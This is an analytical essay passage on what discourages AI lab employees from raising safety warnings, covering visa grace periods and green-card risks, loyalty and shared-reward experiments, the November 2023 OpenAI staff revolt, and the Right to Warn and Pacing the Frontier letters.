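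Under the current rule, a visa-dependent employee whose job ends may stay in the US for up to 60 consecutive days, or until her approved stay runs out if that comes sooner, according to Shen's *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. This grace period doesn't give her permission to work, and the government can shorten or refuse it, although Seyfarth's *DHS Strikes Again* (2026) notes that USCIS has rarely done so.

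The 60 days also apply to people who resign, according to EIG Law's *USCIS Updates Guidance for Nonimmigrant Workers Following an Employment Termination*. So a visa holder who resigned in protest and explained why, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, would face the same deadline as one who was fired. The period usually starts the day after the last day of pay, so a company can offer a departing employee an extra month to find a sponsor by keeping her on the payroll for another month. She might sign a restrictive exit agreement to get it.

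To stay and keep working, she needs a new employer to file a petition before the grace period ends. She can generally start the new job as soon as USCIS receives the petition, according to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating 60-Day Grace Period For Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*.

Some people who can't find a sponsor in time apply for visitor status, or for dependent status through a spouse, while they keep looking. Mondaq's *Laid-Off H-1B Workers* warns that USCIS has begun to question these applications more closely. If USCIS refuses one, it may later approve a new employer's petition only if the worker leaves the country and re-enters.

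### A dismissal in January 2027

Suppose a lab dismisses an H-1B researcher eleven days after she gives a warning. Under the rules now in force, a fairly quick job search might go like this:

| Date | Day of grace period | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | – | She tells her manager and the California Attorney General that a model failed a safety test |
| 15 January | – | The lab dismisses her and stops her pay |
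| 12 February | 28 | A rival lab offers her a job |
| 24 February | 40 | The Labor Department certifies the rival's statement about her pay and conditions |
| 1 March | 45 | The rival files its petition, and she can start work |
| 16 March | 60 | The grace period ends |

She has about two weeks to spare. If the offer had taken six weeks instead of four, the rival would have filed on 15 March, one day before the deadline. If only 25 days had remained on her approved stay when she lost her job, her time would have run out on 9 February, before she had an offer.

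A retaliation claim probably won't help a fired visa holder in time, although a temporary order under SB 53 could save her visa if it put her back on the payroll within the 60-day grace period. A judgment two years later could bring her money, but she might have to collect it from abroad.

### What happens to a green card application

Permanent residence, or a "green card", ends the dependence on an employer. The usual employer-sponsored route has three stages:

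- **Labour certification.** The employer advertises the job and asks the Labor Department to certify that no suitable American worker is available. The certification belongs to that employer and that job.
- **Immigrant petition.** The employer asks USCIS to approve the worker for a green card. If it does, her place in the queue dates from the day the employer applied for labour certification.
- **Application for residence.** She can apply for the green card itself once her turn comes. People from countries with little demand may wait only briefly, but Indian and Chinese applicants often wait for years.

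Before 2017, a worker who left her sponsor at the second stage could lose the ability to extend her H-1B beyond its sixth year, according to Littler, an employment law firm. Since January 2017, a petition approved at least 180 days before the employer withdraws it has generally remained valid, unless USCIS finds fraud or an error. If the approval is more recent, a withdrawal cancels it, but the worker normally keeps her place in the queue.

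The researcher in the timeline could therefore lose anything from very little to everything she had built up:

| Her position on 15 January 2027 | What she keeps | Does the 16 March deadline still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab was still seeking labour certification | Nothing | Yes |
| USCIS approved the lab's petition in January 2024, and she is still waiting for her turn | Her place in the queue, and the ability to renew her H-1B after six years | Yes |
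| She applied for residence more than 180 days ago | The application, if her next job is similar | Usually not, because a pending application lets her stay |

The researcher in the middle row has spent three years in the queue, but that gives her no extra time to find a new sponsor. Her next employer will also have to repeat the first two stages, which commonly takes well over a year. She would keep her place in the queue, though, even if she had to leave the country.

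Employees near the end of their six years with no approved petition have the most to lose, because a new employer may not have time to complete the early stages before their visas run out. As with a vesting cliff, an employee who expects an approval in two months has a strong reason to avoid trouble until then.

Someone who has reached the last stage of the green card process is safer, but less so than before. Pabian Law (2026) warns employers that a pending green card application may not protect a person from immigration enforcement. In December 2025 the government also cut the maximum length of work permits in certain categories from five years to 18 months (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

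Outstanding researchers can petition for a green card without their employer, on the ground of extraordinary ability or the national interest, and a dismissal doesn't cancel the petition. Many senior people at the labs could probably qualify, although applicants from India and China would still have to wait.

### O-1 holders, transferees and staff in London

The O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, has no lottery and no six-year limit, so a well-known researcher can get one when the H-1B isn't available. It still depends on a sponsor, and the same 60 days apply when the job ends. Unlike an H-1B holder, an O-1 holder generally has to wait for USCIS to approve the new employer's petition before starting work.

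People who transfer within a multinational company, for example from DeepMind's London office to California, may hold an L-1 visa, which doesn't let them work for a rival. To move, they would need a different visa, and for a first H-1B they would usually have to enter the lottery.

DeepMind's foreign staff in London may hold a Skilled Worker visa, which also requires a sponsor. When the job ends, the employer tells the Home Office, which normally writes to the worker and shortens her permission to stay to 60 days. The 60 days run from that decision, not her last day at work, so she may get several more weeks than her American counterpart. But she can't start with a new sponsor until the Home Office approves a new application. Researchers on Britain's Global Talent visa have no sponsor and can change jobs freely.

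### What has changed since 2025

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B petitions, mainly those for workers outside the United States. Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) lists the exemptions, which include people who already have an H-1B visa and people in the country whose employers want to extend or change their status. The researcher in the timeline would therefore be exempt if her new lab filed in time, but her next employer might have to pay if she had to go abroad and her visa had expired.

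Employers do not currently have to pay the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. A federal judge in Massachusetts ruled against it in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). Trump extended the fee for another year in September, and a judge in California blocked it at the end of that month. The government has appealed both decisions, but USCIS has begun approving some petitions without the payment, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* (2026). Employers still face some risk because USCIS says the government intends to collect the money if the relevant court order is no longer in effect, National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) reports.

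The Department of Homeland Security has separately proposed, but not finalised, a $103,265 fee for H-1B petitions that count towards the annual limit. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) explains that it would apply to first-time applicants already in the country, such as international students who want to stay and work. A lab that gives new staff equity worth $2 million can afford either fee, but a small safety organisation might hire someone else.

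A third proposal, which matters far more to people considering a warning, would abolish the 60-day grace period for H-1B, O-1, L-1 and several other visas. DHS proposed the change on 11 September 2026. IANS's *H-1B grace period plan draws 31,000 comments* (2026) counted 31,383 public comments by the closing date in November. There was no final rule when El Cronista's *Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the U.S* (2026) covered the proposal after comments closed.

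Under the proposal, the researcher in the timeline would lose her lawful status on 16 January, the day after her dismissal. Shen expects many workers to rush to apply for visitor status, and a new employer's petition would then have to wait until USCIS had approved that application. Otherwise the researcher would have to leave the country and wait abroad for a petition, perhaps a visa appointment, and readmission. A law firm quoted in Business Standard's *H-1B shock* says USCIS could still choose to forgive a lapse in status. Manifest Law (2026) notes that it is unclear under the proposal when a job ends for someone on severance pay or garden leave.

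If the rule takes effect, a cautious visa holder would find her next job before warning anyone. That could delay the warning by weeks or months, and a lab can release a model in that time.

Travel has also become riskier. Allyn (2025) reported in *Apple, Google tell workers on visas to avoid leaving the U.S.* that in December 2025, law firms working with the two companies told some of the companies' employees on visas not to leave the country. Consulates had begun to check up to five years of applicants' social media, and some appointments were running months late. An employee who goes home to renew her visa could get stuck there. She may also post less if she knows that an official will read her posts, though there is no sign that consular officers object to criticism of AI companies.

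### Immigration rules on retaliation

US immigration law forbids employers to dismiss, blacklist or otherwise punish H-1B workers for reporting suspected breaches of the H-1B programme's own labour rules, which cover matters such as pay and working conditions. If a worker has credible documents showing such retaliation, USCIS may excuse a lapse in her status when a new employer files a petition for her. These protections would cover a researcher who reported that her lab underpaid its visa holders, but not one who reported that a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon.

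A broader rule covers people in the green card queue. A worker whose employer's petition has been approved, but whose turn hasn't come, can ask for a one-year work permit because of "compelling circumstances". USCIS's *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025), which the agency has since archived as out of date, listed this option. Official guidance has treated a dispute with an employer or employer retaliation as a possible compelling circumstance, and it doesn't limit this to labour violations. An AI safety warning might therefore qualify, especially if the lab had broken SB 53. But USCIS can refuse, and someone who works on this permit gives up her H-1B status. The permit also isn't available to newer employees without an approved petition.

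Besides special visas for some witnesses, workers may also be able to request deferred action, a temporary decision not to deport someone. In 2023 DHS made this easier for workers involved in labour investigations. Deferred action mainly helps people who have no legal status, and in June 2026 DHS proposed restricting work permits for people who receive it (*Clarification of Discretionary Employment Authorization for Certain Aliens*, 2026).

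California also bars employers from threatening to report a worker's immigration status in retaliation for using her rights under the state's labour code, which now includes SB 53's whistleblower rules. This gives little protection to an H-1B holder, because the lab must notify USCIS when her job ends anyway. If the lab dismissed her, it must also offer to pay for her journey home.

### How many lab employees are affected?

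The labs don't appear to publish how many of their staff hold temporary visas. The available figures count people by birthplace or education. Kraus cites an estimate that about 72% of elite AI researchers earned their first degree outside the United States, and says about a third come from India or China. He reports that roughly 70% of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad.

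None of these figures measures visa dependence. Someone who studied in Beijing or was born in Mumbai may already have a green card or US citizenship. The 72% estimate also describes elite researchers in general, not the staff of American labs.

Some evidence suggests that visas worry people in the field. In a 2021 survey that Kraus cites, 69% of US-based AI researchers said immigration problems facing foreign researchers and students seriously hindered high-quality research. He also quotes an OpenAI researcher who complained in 2025 about "visa horror stories" after a colleague struggled to get a green card. Parul Koul, a Google engineer who leads the Alphabet Workers' Union, told Allyn that H-1B holders would be particularly vulnerable in layoffs.

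### How foreign workers behave

Research on foreign workers covers where they work more than whether they report wrongdoing. Michael Roach and John Skrentny surveyed 2,324 people who earned science and engineering PhDs at US universities between 2010 and 2016 and then went into industrial research. Physics World's *Visa policies may restrict access to talent for US tech start-ups* reports that only 6.8% of the foreign graduates worked at start-ups, compared with 15.8% of the Americans, although both groups were equally likely to apply for such jobs and to get offers. Roach and Skrentny suggest that foreign graduates feared a start-up might fail to get them a visa, or might collapse and leave them without one.

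Several of the best-known people who have warned about technology companies went on to found their own organisations. A visa holder would find that much harder, since a new organisation with little money and no track record may be a poor sponsor. She probably has fewer options after a warning than their careers suggest.

Other evidence suggests that sponsored workers are more mobile than commonly believed. The economists Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie used a national survey of college graduates to compare temporary visa holders with similar Americans. The two groups changed jobs voluntarily at similar rates, but the rate for visa holders rose sharply when they got permanent residence. This is consistent with visa holders being able to change jobs but putting it off while a green card is pending. It doesn't show whether they also put off complaints.

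The best evidence on complaints comes from workers in a very different position from AI researchers. Amanda Grittner and Matthew Johnson studied the county-by-county spread of Secure Communities, a US programme that increased deportations. At workplaces with Hispanic workers, complaints to safety regulators fell while injuries rose, so workers with something to report seem to have stayed silent out of fear. But many of the workers most at risk of deportation had no legal status. A researcher with a valid visa and a lawyer has much less to fear, and there seems to be little research on whether such researchers report misconduct less often than colleagues who don't need a visa.

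### Can a good researcher just find another sponsor?

Scott Alexander's point about the scarcity of good researchers probably holds for the most famous ones, whom another lab would sponsor almost at once. It is less convincing for everyone else, because a slow job search is much riskier for someone facing a visa deadline than for a citizen living on savings.

In the timeline, the paperwork took 17 days, so the researcher needed an offer within about six weeks. If her chance of an offer each week is p, her chance of missing the deadline is (1 − p)⁶.

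| Chance of an offer each week | Average search | Chance of missing the deadline | Chance of still having no offer after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 weeks | 1.6% | Almost zero |
| 25% | 4 weeks | 18% | Less than 0.1% |
| 10% | 10 weeks | 53% | 6% |

A junior evaluator might be in the bottom row of the table. She would very probably find a job within six months, so if she were a citizen, a dismissal would cost her a few months' pay. If she were on an H-1B, she would more likely than not miss the deadline. An accusation of leaking could also slow a stronger candidate's job search enough to put them in a lower row.

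A researcher who misses the deadline to find a new visa sponsor might still continue her career abroad, since several labs have offices in London and elsewhere. But moving could force her spouse to give up a job and her children to change schools in the middle of the year. A single researcher who would be happy to live in London has much less to fear.

Money helps less with this problem than with the others. An employee who has sold $8 million of shares still needs a legal basis to stay in San Francisco. As Kraus described the plan in 2025, the Trump administration's Gold Card would offer her a faster route to residence for $1 million plus a $15,000 processing fee. If she came from India or China, she might still wait years for residence.

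## Loyalty, shared mission and the OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023

An employee who has sold her shares, holds a green card and could easily find another job may still decide not to warn, because a warning would hurt people she likes or a project she believes in.

The largest display of solidarity at a frontier lab came in November 2023, when about 95% of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The staff also had a lot of money at stake and good reasons to be angry with the board, so the threat is weaker evidence of loyalty than it looks.

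### How loyalty can keep an employee quiet

Most directly, a warning can hurt her friends. If it delays a launch or a share sale, everyone on her team pays for it. Take the invented engineer with $2 million in units, who would lose about $135,000 from a six-month delay. Suppose nine teammates hold the same amount, and she cares half as much about each teammate's money as about her own. To her, the delay then feels like a loss of

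$135,000 × (1 + 9 × 0.5) = $742,500

Selling her own shares first removes only $135,000 of this. Loyalty can therefore keep someone under financial pressure even after she has no money of her own at risk.

An employee may also fear that her colleagues will shut her out. Social pressure was common among the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied. A court that orders a company to rehire her can't make her old team trust her. Still, some critics keep their friends. Daniel Kokotajlo criticised OpenAI publicly after he resigned, and four months later he had friends who still worked on safety there, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024).

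Another employee may think that her lab is safer than its rivals and that slowing it down would help a less safe one. Staff at several labs can believe this at once, but at most one lab can be the safest. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. He wasn't surprised that companies decide it would be good for humanity if they won the race, since "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". Even if the employee is right, her belief gives her more reason to avoid a newspaper interview than to keep a failed test from the board.

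An employee's belief that she can do more good by staying is harder to dismiss, because it is sometimes true. Kokotajlo thinks he probably made a positive difference at OpenAI. But an employee can hold this belief for years without ever using her influence. If she keeps quiet about one model to preserve her say over the next, she will have the same reason to keep quiet when the next one arrives. Kokotajlo had started thinking about leaving before the November crisis, and told Goldman that "in retrospect, I should have just done it".

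Loyalty can also favour speaking out. Sophie Zhang, who leaked an internal memo after Facebook fired her, said she had felt caught between loyalty to the company and loyalty to the world. *Conflicting Loyalties* (van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) uses her case to argue that many whistleblowers are torn in this way. In its three studies with 929 participants, people who thought about a situation more abstractly were more willing to blow the whistle, particularly when loyalty was on their minds. The paper's explanation is that abstract thinking draws attention to large groups such as humanity, and concrete thinking to immediate colleagues.

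OpenAI asked its staff to be loyal to its mission. Fortune (2023) reported that employees signed an obligation that the founding charter, which commits the company to benefiting all of humanity, "always comes first". A researcher who took that literally might feel obliged either to warn or to protect the company she thought most likely to fulfil the charter.

### Loyalty and reporting at work

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) provides the best large-scale evidence. It analysed answers from 42,020 US federal employees to a 2010 survey. Of these, 3,770 had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. Just under half of them, 1,764 people, reported it to someone who could act, such as a supervisor, an inspector or a journalist, while 1,312 told nobody. The analysis excluded 601 who had told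 only friends, family, co-workers or an unspecified person.

People who cared more about loyalty to their organisation were less likely to report, while those who cared more about fairness to outsiders were more likely to. These links held after the researchers allowed for other factors, including fear of retaliation and whether the agency had taught its staff how to report.

The survey asked people about their values after they had decided whether to report, so some may have described their values in a way that justified their decision. Dungan and colleagues therefore ran a second, more controlled study of American workers online, and found the same pattern. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) also reports an experiment in which participants prompted to think about loyalty were less willing to report a fellow participant than those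 prompted to think about fairness. That makes it more likely that loyalty causes some silence, at least when the stakes are low.

### What shared rewards do to honesty

Lab employees own shares in the same company, so they all gain when it does well. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* suggests that this could lead them to censor themselves, citing an experiment with professional auditors, whose job is to report honestly on other people's work (Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues, 2017, *Incentives for dishonesty*).

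Researchers recruited 95 internal auditors at two conferences in Germany. Each auditor had three minutes to find the ten wrong answers in a list of 30 sums. Each then received the correct answers and another participant's sheet, and reported that person's score. The auditors knew they could report any number without consequences.

For 50 of them, these reports determined everyone's pay. When each person earned money only for her own score, the reports were accurate on average. When two people shared their earnings equally, each received €1 for every point either of them scored, so an auditor who added three points to her partner's score earned them an extra €3 each. Here, reported scores were 16% higher than the real ones. Eleven auditors reported a perfect score for their partner, but only two partners had achieved one.

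Under shared pay, though, 35 of the 50 people reported the true score. By 2020, Balafoutas and colleagues had replicated the results with students.

The compliance paper cites this as evidence that employees may act dishonestly "as a group", which slightly overstates what the auditors did. They didn't know who their partners were and couldn't coordinate with them. Each inflated a stranger's score on her own because both would be paid more. This raises a different worry, that a shared reward can distort reports without any code of silence.

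Competition had the opposite effect. When only the better performer in a pair won the prize, auditors understated their opponents' scores by 22%. An employee might be too eager to find fault with a team that competes with their own for promotions or computing power.

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) tried to separate the wish for money from the wish to help a partner. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. A second player saw the report, rolled privately and reported too. If the two numbers matched, each player received that number in euros. Otherwise, neither received anything. Each pair played 20 rounds, and honest pairs should match in about 17% of them.

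| Who gained from a match | Share of rounds in which players reported a match |
|---|---|
| Nobody lied (expected result) | 17% |
| One person who played both roles | 55% |
| Both players equally | 82% |
| Only the first player, because the second got €1 whatever happened | 42% |

The condition in the last row of the table is the closest to loyalty, because the second player gained nothing from a false match. Pairs still reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would. People also seemed to follow their partners' example. In the version with equal rewards, five first players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time, compared with only a third of the other second players.

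These experiments involved small lies to a researcher, usually for a few euros. An employee who hides a dangerous result could be putting her own family at risk, which should make her more careful. But she has known her teammates for years, and may only have to stay silent.

### Five days in November 2023

The board removed Altman on Friday 17 November. It said he "was not consistently candid in his communications" and gave no further explanation, Fortune (2023) reported. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, but by Sunday evening the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, according to *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023).

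Just before midnight that same night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI lab (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI.

On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter demanding that the whole board resign and reinstate both men. Otherwise, the signatories "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft operation, which had assured them all of jobs, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member who had helped push Altman out, also signed. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it.

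Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725 signatures among about 770 employees. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* put the number at 737, or 96%.

Talks continued while Nadella made clear he wouldn't oppose Altman's return. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) quotes a memo assuring staff that "we have a plan that we are working towards". Altman returned five days after his dismissal, with a changed board. Kokotajlo told Goldman that three directors who focused on the safety of advanced AI had lost their seats.

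### The share sale at risk

When the board fired Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital, and possibly others, had a tender offer open to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to end in early December, and the buyers hadn't yet paid. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned.

The private market for OpenAI shares also dried up on the Friday, with hundreds of millions of dollars of deals still pending, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The week before, sellers had offered blocks of shares at prices that implied a valuation of more than $100 billion. Some investors were considering valuing their OpenAI holdings at zero, apparently to put pressure on the board.

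An employee who held $2 million of shares and expected them to lose half their value without Altman stood to lose $1 million. She risked almost nothing by signing the letter, because it said only that she might resign. After Altman returned, the stock sale was set to go ahead after all (Nover, *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale*), and it closed the following February.

### Money, loyalty or anger?

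Some employees later described the threat to leave as a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarises accounts that current and former staff gave to Business Insider. These staff said they disliked the idea of working for Microsoft, which they saw as slow and bureaucratic, and worried that they would lose money by moving. If they didn't want to go to Microsoft, the letter was mainly a way to restore the old company and the share sale.

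There were also signs of real attachment. The Guardian reported that many employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan about colleagues that doesn't mention Altman. Some signatories said they were risking work-dependent visas, which *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk* (Carter, 2023) describes as a sign of how much loyalty Altman inspired. Their signing complicates the idea that visa holders always stay quiet, but the risk was probably smaller than it looked, because they hadn't resigned, hundreds of colleagues had signed with them, and a very large employer had promised them all jobs.

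Murati's testimony makes personal loyalty to Altman a less convincing explanation, at least for senior staff. She said Altman had created chaos, undermined her and sometimes deceived her, yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. She feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk's lawyers wanted to discredit Altman, but Murati was under oath and her account only partly helped their case.

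Sutskever confirmed in an October 2025 deposition (*Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*) that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo before Altman's dismissal. He later testified that he had spent months gathering evidence (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Few people can have had stronger doubts about Altman, but Sutskever signed the letter within three days of the dismissal. He may have decided that saving the company mattered more than removing its leader, so his signature doesn't show that he trusted Altman again.

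The board's failure to explain itself gave staff another reason to sign. Even Murati, whom the directors had chosen to run the company, pressed them for a fuller justification. Later reporting suggested that the board did have specific complaints. Transformer mentions an allegation that Altman had falsely led one director to believe that a fellow director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Helen Toner removed from the board. An engineer who knew none of this on the Monday would have seen four people wreck her company over a vague remark about candour, and could have signed without caring about Altman or her shares.

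The board might have faced a smaller revolt if it had explained why it fired Sam Altman. But the directors would have had to publish private complaints about him when they might soon be negotiating with him, and some of the staff might not have believed them.

### The people who didn't sign

Transformer reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, who were known for their concern about AI safety or policy, appeared not to have signed. When Transformer's writer pointed this out on Twitter, Aschenbrenner liked the post. The four are among the 33 people missing from Maginative's count. Some of the other 29 may have objected to the letter too, while others may just have been on holiday.

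Kokotajlo probably had a large financial interest in Altman's return, since most of his family's wealth was in OpenAI equity. If he didn't sign the staff letter demanding Altman's reinstatement, some other consideration outweighed the money. Leike called on the board to resign, which the letter also demanded, but he apparently didn't sign it. He may have been angry with the directors without wanting Altman back, although he could have had other reasons.

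All four had left by the middle of May 2024, including Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed. Kokotajlo estimated that by August only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of advanced AI remained. He described those who left as "individually giving up", but he couldn't speak to the reasons for every departure. Safety staff who had stayed to preserve their influence seem to have lost confidence in it, though some of those who remained moved to other teams and did similar work.

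The revolt is also relevant to the belief that one's own lab is safer than its rivals. OpenAI had an unusual structure in which a nonprofit board could overrule commercial interests. The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had no such board. If they meant it, they can't have thought the structure was essential to safety. Some may have thought it was essential and been bluffing, but they were still willing to see the board's members driven out for using their power.

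### How much pressure was there to sign?

Employees could follow the letter's progress on an internal message board, according to *OpenAI Staff Threatens Exodus, Jeopardizing Company’s Future* (2023). Those who had not signed stood out more as signatures accumulated. When the letter had 500 signatures, about a third of the staff had not signed, so a missing name meant little. By 737 signatures, only one employee in 23 was missing.

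One researcher posted that everyone at OpenAI was united. A colleague who disagreed had to either contradict him publicly or let people assume she agreed.

Managers had their own reasons to want staff to stay united. Murati testified that she feared researchers would leave for DeepMind or for Musk's company xAI. Rallying them around partners such as Microsoft became a key part of her plan to hold OpenAI together, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report based on Forbes. This doesn't show that anyone threatened people who refused to sign. But Murati and Sutskever were executives, and a junior engineer deciding whether to add her name may have experienced those days differently.

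### Why the revolt can't isolate one cause

Money, attachment to colleagues and anger at the board could all have led the same employee to sign the letter. To tell these motives apart, we would need to look at people who had only some of them, such as new employees with no equity to sell or engineers who had never worked with Altman.

The high turnout limits how much any one of these reasons can explain. Suppose 300 of the 770 employees had no shares they could sell. Even if all 33 people who didn't sign were in that group, the other 267, or 89% of the group, did sign, so the chance to sell shares immediately can't have been necessary for most of them. Likewise, if 300 employees hardly knew Altman, at least 267 of them signed.

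However, an employee with no shares to sell that month might still have held unvested units that would be worthless if OpenAI collapsed, and might also have signed because their whole team had. The order in which people signed would be more informative than the total, because the earliest signatories faced the least pressure from names already on the list. Money would look like a stronger motive if those signatories were mostly long-serving staff with large holdings, while loyalty would look more important if whole teams signed within minutes of each other.

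### Signing a letter is different from hiding a danger

An employee who signed joined hundreds of colleagues in supporting a popular leader against a board that had lost the confidence of its staff. By contrast, most people who give a warning act alone or in a small group, and often have to accuse someone their colleagues admire. So we can't take the 95% as an estimate of how many OpenAI employees would have kept quiet about a dangerous model.

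The signatures also don't show that the staff were suppressing a warning. The board hadn't told them that Altman's dismissal was about a dangerous system, and most of them probably had no evidence about his conduct. Many may have thought they were protecting safety research by keeping the company together.

The revolt is more relevant to what can happen after a warning. Sutskever took his evidence to directors who had the power to act on it, and they did. His colleagues, who hadn't seen the evidence, forced the directors to reverse their decision within five days. An OpenAI employee who later found something damaging about a senior leader could reasonably worry that persuading the board wouldn't be enough, and that her colleagues might blame her for the upheaval.

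An employee with evidence against Altman would also have had trouble giving it discreetly. In March 2024 OpenAI put Altman back on the board after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share relevant information with the investigators confidentially. To come forward, they would have had to identify themselves at a company where nearly everyone had just signed a letter demanding Altman's return.

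## What the people who did speak, and the surveys, show

Many lab employees have said publicly that AI could be catastrophic. Far fewer have publicly accused their own employer of something specific, and most of those who did had already left or stayed anonymous. Fear of losing money or work would produce roughly this pattern. But the people who leave a lab may also be the ones who worried most about it, and nobody knows how many employees saw a danger and told no one.

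### The Right to Warn letter

OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement clauses on 23 May 2024. Twelve days later, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked at OpenAI or had done so:

| Signatories | Gave their names | Stayed anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
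| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that having left OpenAI made no difference to who gave a name. The five OpenAI names would then be a random pick from eleven people, and the chance that all five would be former staff is

C(7,5) / C(11,5) = 21 / 462 = 4.5%

So the split probably isn't an accident, although the group is tiny and its members may have agreed among themselves who would go public.

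Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory who gave his name while working at a lab. He may have had less to lose than the four current OpenAI employees who signed anonymously, because Google DeepMind belonged to a publicly traded company and that spring's scandal was about OpenAI. Two former OpenAI employees also stayed anonymous, even though the company had just promised never to take away vested equity. They may have doubted the promise, worried about how a new employer would react, or just disliked publicity.

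The timing suggests that the contracts had been keeping people from speaking out. But twelve days is a short time to recruit 13 people and agree on a text, so the group may have started before OpenAI backed down. The scandal had also made journalists unusually interested in hearing from former staff.

The signatories asked the labs to stop banning criticism over risks and to stop threatening critics' vested equity. They also asked for a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for a culture in which staff could raise concerns publicly if they protected trade secrets. Their last request was that the labs not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed, a protection California's SB 53 doesn't provide. OpenAI told InformationWeek that rigorous debate was crucial and that it had removed the non-disparagement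 clause from its exit paperwork, but it didn't address the other requests in its reply.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who backed him

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months when he resigned in September 2026. He told Axios that the company's staff have to stay six months before any stock vests. If the invented engineer's $5 million grant vested evenly over four years, she would own $625,000 of it after six months.

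He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and a warning about AI in general could lower the value of those shares too. He also didn't accuse Anthropic of wrongdoing. He said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that companies under pressure to race would cut corners in their oversight. We can therefore learn little from his case about what happens to someone who reveals a failed safety test.

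Giving up equity can make a warning more convincing. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, host Nathan Labenz suggests that Kokotajlo's story caught on partly because he had risked so much of his own money. Labenz thinks Leopold Aschenbrenner's story had less effect because people could dismiss him as promoting his next project. The same reasoning may help explain why Coxon's post got more than 115 million views. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the dangers to raise their valuations. That charge is harder to make against someone who has just given up his shares.

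Two colleagues backed him publicly while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company didn't yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising highly capable models, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

Neither was contradicting management. Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", and OpenAI's leaders had described AI's progress in alarming terms only days earlier. Joshua Achiam's case is a better test of whether someone can criticise an employer and stay. In autumn 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed more than seven nonprofits for their communications about Elon Musk and information on their funding. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, dissented publicly. A list from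 July 2026 still gives OpenAI as his employer, so he seems to have kept his job for at least nine months. But he was objecting to something the press had already reported, so he didn't need to reveal any secrets.

### A letter the employers supported

That list comes from "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading labs published on 28 July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the employees wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They didn't ask for an immediate one. Fortune (2026) names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories.

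akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, has 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller companies. By the next day there were 1,224, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the statement, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

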